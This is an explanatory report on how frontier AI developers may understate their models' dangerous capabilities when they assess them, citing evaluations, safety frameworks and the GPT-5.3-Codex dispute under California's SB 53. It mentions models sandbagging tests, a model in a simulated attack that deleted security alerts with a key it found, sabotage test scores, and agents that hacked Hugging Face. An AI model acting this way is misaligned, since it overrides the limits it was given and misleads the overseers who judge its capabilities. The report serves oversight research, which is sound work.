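# Detecting underreporting when frontier AI developers assess their own capability milestones

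## What counts as underreporting a capability milestone?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies that name the levels of AI ability the company considers dangerous or close to dangerous. These levels are called capability thresholds, or milestones. When one of its models reaches a milestone, the company must report it, add safeguards, or both under its framework. The company that built the model nearly always chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and announces the result. This self-assessment leaves room for underreporting, meaning a public or official report that puts a model's capability below what the evidence supports. Some underreporting is lying, but much of it need not be, since a weak test, a generous reading of an unclear result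 or a delay can also lead a company to understate a model's capability.

METR, a US nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' risk assessments, proposed frameworks of this sort in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds. These most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on these voluntary policies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still write their own thresholds.

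### What a threshold looks like

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No exam for a model directly measures this effect on people, so developers infer it from substitutes, such as question sets or trials in which novices attempt a task with a model's help. METR found that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility.

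The most detailed dispute of 2026 involves the threshold for automated AI research and development in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which the company defines as a doubling of the rate.

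Anthropic gives a worked example of the doubling. Suppose that in a baseline year developers triple their computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily make models improve twice as fast, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power.

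The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without them. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so the doubling can count before it shows in Anthropic's data.

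Nearly every term in that definition calls for judgement. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models, so the baseline and the share of the speedup caused by AI are both estimates. Competent people with the same data can disagree about whether the definition is met.

The threshold also serves as an early warning because it is set below the dangerous level, which leaves time to prepare after a crossing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. An unreported crossing of this kind may cause no immediate harm, but it deprives outsiders of months they could have used to prepare.

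Developers can and do rewrite their thresholds. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) recorded a determination on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold then in force. A year earlier, the company had split its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Two weeks after the determination, it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, and the current table of thresholds has no entry-level step. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. None of this is underreporting in itself, but anyone who alleges an unreported crossing has to say which version of the threshold the model crossed and whether that version applied at the time.

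### Who decides at each step

Anthropic's policy shows who makes the decisions behind a published statement about one of its models. Staff choose which tests to run and when. They also choose how much elicitation to do, which means how much effort to put into bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared state an intention to elicit full capabilities. Anthropic's subject experts then weigh the test scores alongside other evidence and draft an assessment, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only when its case for going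 ahead rests largely on how little risk it adds to what other developers already impose.

The public mainly sees two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports its capability and safety tests. A risk report covers risk across a developer's models, including unreleased ones, and is not tied to a release. Anthropic promises one every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes threat models, numbered claims, a list of limitations and a separate note on how it covers unreleased models. The company may redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

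Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed it, the review that could have caught the mistake is not required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, and Anthropic has brought in METR voluntarily, which produced most of the public evidence on this threshold.

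The deadline for internal models works the same way. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model it is using internally poses risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. If the company has used the model for four months without making that determination, it has not missed the deadline.

### Why a milestone matters before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will be used internally first, and some only internally, because AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A model that can do some of that work is therefore worth most to the company that owns it, and a company that pulls ahead by using it has less reason to sell it to rivals.

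A mild example is Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best at the time. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models, which a rule requiring only system cards at release would not.

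Pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, suits products that endanger their buyers. METR has argued that powerful AI is different because merely possessing it puts other people at risk. Thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it in private, and an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage the research it works on. The release date hardly matters for the AI research threshold, because a model can speed up the building of its successor on the company's own computers without ever being released.

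In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, responded to this worry by demanding disclosure in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) He guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected the gap to grow, because the leaders of a company that had built AGI would fear public backlash, a shutdown and faster rivals. If progress ran at twice its ordinary pace, as in Anthropic's threshold, a nine-month delay would hide eighteen months of ordinary progress.

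Kokotajlo's main argument was that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge, in a hurry, whether the system was trustworthy, when they had reasons to hope that it was. He thought they would probably get it wrong, and that the same small group would hold unprecedented power if they got it right. He had once opposed openness because he thought it would feed a race, but changed his mind when he concluded that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway. He proposed that companies publicly commit to posting their best internal results on all the capability measures of interest once their models reach a stated score on certain benchmarks. At that point they would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally.

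He conceded that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but judged this acceptable. Developers weigh the tradeoff differently. When Anthropic removed material from METR's work in 2026, it said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If competitors can learn from internal results which research to pursue, publishing those results might warn people to prepare but also leave them less time to do it. Nobody has measured how large that effect is.

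METR also asked for responsible disclosure of dangerous capabilities, even in models that never leave the company. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wanted companies to disclose a capability closer to when they notice it. He complained that under self-assessment, companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

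### Five ways a crossing goes unreported

A model may have crossed a capability threshold, or be so close that informed people disagree about whether it has, without the public knowing. The possible explanations differ in what the developer believed, which determines whether anyone lied and where an investigator should look.

| What happened | True state | Developer's belief | Report | A lie? | Where evidence would lie |
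|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Crossed | None, or a guess | Nothing, or "no sign of it" | Only if it implies a test | Missing or late results |
| Weak test | Crossed | Not crossed | "Not crossed" | No | Test methods; a stronger rerun |
| Favourable reading | Crossed or borderline | Probably not crossed | "Not crossed" | No, but possibly overconfident | The underlying data |
| Silence or delay | Crossed | Crossed | Nothing yet, or "not crossed" | Yes, if it denies the crossing | Internal records; employees |
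| Two accounts | Crossed or borderline | Crossed or unsure | Fuller in private than in public | Sometimes | A comparison of the two versions |

When a developer releases a model without publishing its safety results, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the testing or is late to report it. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer observed that for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing on its model. Neither case is evidence that a model had reached a capability milestone.

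Weak testing is easier to detect, provided the developer describes its methods. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take several attempts and keep the best. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Outsiders can rerun the tests with the missing techniques if the model has been released, but they need access from the developer to test an internal model.

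A favourable reading becomes more likely as tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer show whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its AI research threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August it was less sure of its view of Model 2 than of earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was criticising the argument, not accusing Anthropic of concealment. Outsiders also read such evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right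 now*, took METR's public findings of November to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas METR's own review had said only that this was "plausible" for the models of July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

Kokotajlo feared that a company would knowingly stay silent about a milestone, which from outside can look exactly like honest error. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the company believed, which is found in messages, minutes and the memories of staff. A late report can also be innocent if the company itself found out late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in November 2026 Anthropic added to its stock-market prospectus an admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A dated record of who concluded what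 would show whether a company learned of a milestone late or delayed disclosing it, but companies do not normally publish one.

The last way to underreport requires no false statement. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that statement with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. The public statement matched what Anthropic thought most likely but omitted that the estimate was close to two and could plausibly be exceeded. Only someone who had read both versions could have known this, and that person may not be free to explain it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration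 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but could not publish that evidence.

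## How can a developer's choice of tests hide a crossing?

A developer's choice of tests can prevent evidence of a crossing from being produced, whereas redaction can only hide evidence that exists. The company can then miss the crossing along with everyone else. The developer chooses which tests to run and when, which version of the model to test, how to elicit its capabilities, how many attempts to allow, what score counts as crossing a threshold, and how much of this to publish.

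### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that breaks into a practice server can break into servers of that kind, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks the skill. It may have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool, given up early or refused to help. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Testers have no principled way to know that they have drawn out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task may later succeed with better software around it or a little more training.

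When a developer says a model has not crossed a threshold, it is usually inferring that the model can't do what it didn't do in the tests. That inference is only as good as the testers' effort. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it could work in principle for misuse, because testers only have to find more of the model's abilities than an attacker would. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, though they lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model. The inference is weaker for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities no tester found or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging).

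For thresholds about automated AI research, the relevant comparison is with the developer's own engineers, who use the model every day with the company's best internal tools. If the testers use simpler tools, the score will understate what the model already contributes.

Low scores can still be informative. A model that fails the easy parts of a task after serious elicitation probably can't do the whole task. But to draw that conclusion, the reader of a system card has to know how serious the elicitation was.

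### How much elicitation matters

The best-documented example is from 2024 and involves models now long out of date. That April, Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a set of cybersecurity tests for language models. Meta's researchers found that models did poorly at exploiting software bugs and "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense". Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran some of the tests.

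Meta's version gave the model a program's whole source file and asked for a single input string that would exploit the bug, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand's setup, called Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run short scripts, use a debugger and check whether its attack had worked, over as many as 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, in which the model must exploit a program that writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows.

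| Setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Meta's paper had reported a score of 0.05, which is the source of the often-repeated jump "from 5% to 100%". Most of the gain came from the tools. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50. With Naptime and twenty attempts, adding a sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 0.26 to 0.72.

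GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score did not mean that it was a dangerous hacker, because each test program was small and certain to contain a bug. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers. Retesting can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a second group of tests rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but many of those problems had an unintended easy solution, and with that shortcut removed the score was 0.55. The retest did refute Meta's reasoning, since Meta's low scores could not support a conclusion about what the models could do.

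In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that weak elicitation was common among the leading developers as well. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same problems. Anthropic scored the next version, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, an apparent improvement one-tenth the size of the gap between its score and METR's for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman described these examples as cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples therefore show that the gap can be large, but not how often it is.

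### One attempt or many

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.15 and *k* = 8, that chance is about 73%. A developer could truthfully report either 15% or 73% for the same model.

A score based on the best of several attempts is more informative than a single-attempt score when the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Someone who wants a program to run faster can try eight versions and keep the fastest, but someone following a laboratory protocol may lose weeks to each failure. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it reasoned that a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. According to Stein-Perlman, by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models a single attempt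 at AI research tasks.

The formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts when some tasks are harder than others. A model that always solves 15 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 15% however often it tries. Real results usually fall between no gain and the gain the formula predicts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The model solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, where the formula would have predicted 96%. Outsiders can't calculate the multi-attempt score from the single-attempt score, so they need the developer to publish both.

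In 2025, Google DeepMind revised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RE-Bench, the company's only test of AI research ability, from about 0.15 to about 0.72, by Stein-Perlman's figures. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on May 9, gives the corrected score as 0.73 and attributes the change to a recalculation with METR's methodology.

The jump's close resemblance to the eight-attempt example is a coincidence. METR's method gives the model a total budget of 32 hours, which Google divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google then drew repeated random samples of that many runs and took the best score in each. If 0.15 had been a success rate, the formula would have turned it into 93% with 16 attempts and 99.9% with 43. But RE-Bench scores measure the quality of a solution, where 0 is a poor but valid starting solution and 1 is a good human-written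 one, with partial credit in between. The best of many mediocre runs may therefore still be mediocre. On one problem, Google used the average score instead of the best because the model could not see its own score and so could not have picked out its best run.

### What score counts as a crossing

The score rose almost fivefold, but Google did not change its conclusion. The May card described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench. Google later explained that it had set its early warning threshold for this test above human performance because RE-Bench consists of short tasks that need little context, and it expected AI to match people on those first. That is a sensible reason for a high threshold, but Google had not published the threshold, so outsiders could not tell how close the score of 0.73 came to it or whether Google had chosen it before seeing the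 result.

Google also relied on RE-Bench for one of its thresholds that had no dedicated test in 2025. This threshold, which closely resembles Anthropic's, concerns AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Google answered "likely no", reasoning that a model that did poorly on RE-Bench probably couldn't speed up much of the research process. Google kept the sentence with this reasoning in the card after the correction.

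Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that developers did not explain how their test scores supported their conclusions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model was close to saturating one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above. OpenAI also judged that its models did not yet solve professional-level hacking challenges well enough to reach its cybersecurity threshold, although its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them. It did not say what score would have been enough.

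One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high bars, arguing that tests rarely demand long memory or learning on the job, so a model that does brilliantly on them may be much less useful in practice. This may well be right, and would justify ignoring some impressive scores. But a developer that relies on this argument could state it next to the score, so outsiders could check whether it still holds for the next model.

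*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several more direct ways to connect scores with risk. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests the model for a skill that experts think attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices rehearse a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

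The relative method takes little testing, but it repeats any mistake made about the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's stronger models. This is evidence about whether Sonnet 5 has crossed the threshold only if Anthropic judged those stronger models correctly.

### Which version, and when

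By the time a developer finishes a test, it may have a newer model. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. It reasoned that the March version had stayed below the early warning thresholds for biological weapons, AI research and deception, so the May version was unlikely to have reached the dangerous level in those areas.

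Google sets these thresholds low enough that no model built before the next round of testing should reach the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on such a margin. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, or the two may appear together. A better way of using an existing model can also raise its abilities after the test without new training, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Still, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, Google announced this, promised more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

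Testing too early also causes errors, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that some tests reveal little about a model before the later stages of its training. Testing a finished product can mislead too. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score badly on a weapons test because it won't answer, but someone who steals it or gets around its safeguards may be able to get the answers.

The developer also decides when to publish test results. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late, three weeks after the model's release, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Fortune*. The first edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, omitted the results of the dangerous-capability tests and described a report on them as "coming soon".

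### How much developers published

Two studies measured how much of this outsiders could check. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between April and June 2025 about chemical and biological tests of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about a test, such as the number of questions, the scoring method, the elicitation and human scores for comparison. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and all three authors then settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

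Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. No report met the remaining seven. None gave a sample question or a full account of the elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Individual tests were documented much less thoroughly than the combined total suggests. Counting partial credit, OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19.

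Reed and colleagues also showed how an omitted detail can change the meaning of a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed's team added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had faced a harder format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. o3's improvement showed up only when the test's creators later used a harder format, which required models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

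The study covers one area of risk and one kind of test, and measures how well developers described their tests rather than how good the tests were. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other developers had published too little to compare, or nothing for their flagship models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks in which twelve companies set out their commitments before testing. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

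The study's part on risk analysis is the most relevant to detecting a crossing. It includes how companies define acceptable risk and turn it into measurable thresholds. Even a company that combined all its peers' best practices would have scored only 28% on this part, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, and some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for risks they had not already listed, so a dangerous ability outside the usual categories might go untested.

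These percentages depend heavily on the standard used. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. Still, if a framework doesn't specify what would count as a crossing, an outsider will struggle to show that the company failed to report one.

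### Reporting in 2026

Developers now publish much more, and their self-assessments sometimes do report a crossing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats a system card of more than 200 pages as routine. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra, and declared in that card that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. OpenAI had already discussed the assessment before the release, in *Path to Astra*.

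Some of the methods have improved as well. According to noze, OpenAI reported Astra's SRE-Bench results for both one attempt and four, 88.0% and 99.2%, and measured its highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that customers face. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong commentary, quotes OpenAI's method for handling refusals in its biology tests, which is to count them as successes. OpenAI describes this as a "conservative upper bound", but it corrects for refusals and not for poor tools or prompts. The adjustment also makes the results harder to interpret. The commentator thought it probably produced the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores, and otherwise saw less progress than expected.

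### When tests stop working

More disclosure doesn't help much once the tests are saturated. If 60% on a test raises concern, a score of 98% doesn't show how far past the concerning level the model has gone. RE-Bench became saturated quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* table, which uses a different scale from Google's, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 0.07 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 0.97. Tests can also be too hard. In 2025 Google found two of its sets of hacking challenges too easy for Gemini 2.5 and a third too difficult, so none showed much about how far the model had advanced.

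A developer can disclose that a test is saturated or leave this out. In writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it considered one biology test saturated and would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". Stein-Perlman noticed that the Claude 4 report left out this warning and placed the models below the threshold. Anthropic was more open later, when a version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported the score and cautioned that the test appeared saturated.

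The usual remedy is a harder test, but harder tests are slow and expensive to make. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, paid up to $5,000 for a single question. Scores on a new test also can't be compared with older models' scores on earlier tests. Developers therefore now rely more on judgement. Anthropic now surveys its own staff about how much its models help them and lists ways in which the models fall short of its researchers. This may be better evidence about AI research than any short coding problem. But outsiders can't rerun a survey of Anthropic's employees the way they can rerun a coding test on a released model.

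### Why developers want discretion

The Frontier Model Forum says the science is changing too fast for fixed procedures. A threshold tied to a particular test score may be obsolete within months, and a developer that has to follow it could restrict a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Another reason to avoid fixed procedures is that automated tests are quick but give limited insight, whereas trials with human participants are more realistic but take much longer. It makes sense to save these trials for models that might be close to a threshold, but developers then have to rely on the less informative automated tests to decide which models those are.

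Publishing some details of a test is risky. A sample question about weaponising a pathogen could help someone do it, and a precise account of the elicitation might help attackers or competitors. Published questions can also end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish one question with the dangerous parts removed, and give the full details of its elicitation to an independent body that would publicly vouch for it.

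Publishing what results would have changed the developer's verdict seems much less hazardous. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, but neither explained in the 2025 reports how the results would combine to change the verdict. Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would do so, which developers could revise as the science changes. Developers would keep their discretion, but outsiders could see when they had changed their criteria.

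## What did disputes over incomplete capability claims turn on?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the accompanying system card, the company explained how it had intended a passage in its safety framework to be read. Under that reading, OpenAI did not have to apply a set of safeguards that the framework otherwise seemed to require. Within a week, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law. The group built its case by comparing public documents, as outsiders without special access usually must.

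### A High rating without definitive evidence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It could do that by running whole attacks on its own against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting the kinds of software flaws that matter in real attacks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level, but treated it as High because the company could not rule that out.

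OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing this consistently. It gave each skill a test with a warning score. A model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing did not prove High capability, because the tests were easier than attacks on real networks with active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

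GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, varied a great deal between tests. It solved 12 of 15 simulated network scenarios, while the older model solved 8, with one success in 16 tries counting as a solution. The two models did equally well on professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough. If CVE-Bench was the test it failed, the two models were only about three attempts apart out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each.

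Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model and found no clear jump in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, 86% to 68%, but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. The High rating was cautious given these results. The dispute was about what the rating required OpenAI to do next, and the Midas Project did not accuse OpenAI of understating the model's hacking ability.

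### The safeguards that were missing

Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires protections against customers misusing the model, which OpenAI did apply. Fortune (2026) reported at the release that the company was withholding the full access that would let customers automate the model at scale, and was reserving the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. The rating also requires safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place. Because SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own commitment.

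Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the system card had clarified that the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better tests.

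Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the autonomy in question, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt almost any safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

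The condition that OpenAI described is reasonable, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour has fewer chances to do harm on its own than one that can work for days. The problem is how OpenAI decided that the model didn't meet it. OpenAI applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level, but it left them off for autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated the ability. Ruling out long-range autonomy would have been much harder with tests that OpenAI regarded as stand-ins.

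Parts of the system card made that even harder. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed that, the model kept trying similar things without success. This is the sort of behaviour for which a company would want misalignment safeguards, although none of it amounts to working alone for days, and an improvement doesn't mean that a model has reached a threshold.

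Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had also examined a near-final version. When Apollo told it to sabotage another AI system, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and well above human practitioners. Its rate of covert deception was low, though it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about what it knew. Apollo warned that the gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's defence in February was such an argument. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and took place in a closed environment, so they didn't show that the model could get away with sabotage inside a company.

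OpenAI may well have meant the autonomy condition all along. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI published the clarification in the same document as the first model whose compliance depended on it. If OpenAI had amended the framework a month earlier, critics could have objected to the change, but there would have been no possible violation.

### What the attorney general did

SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model has become public since.

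Nine months later, on November 16, Bonta did sue OpenAI, over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

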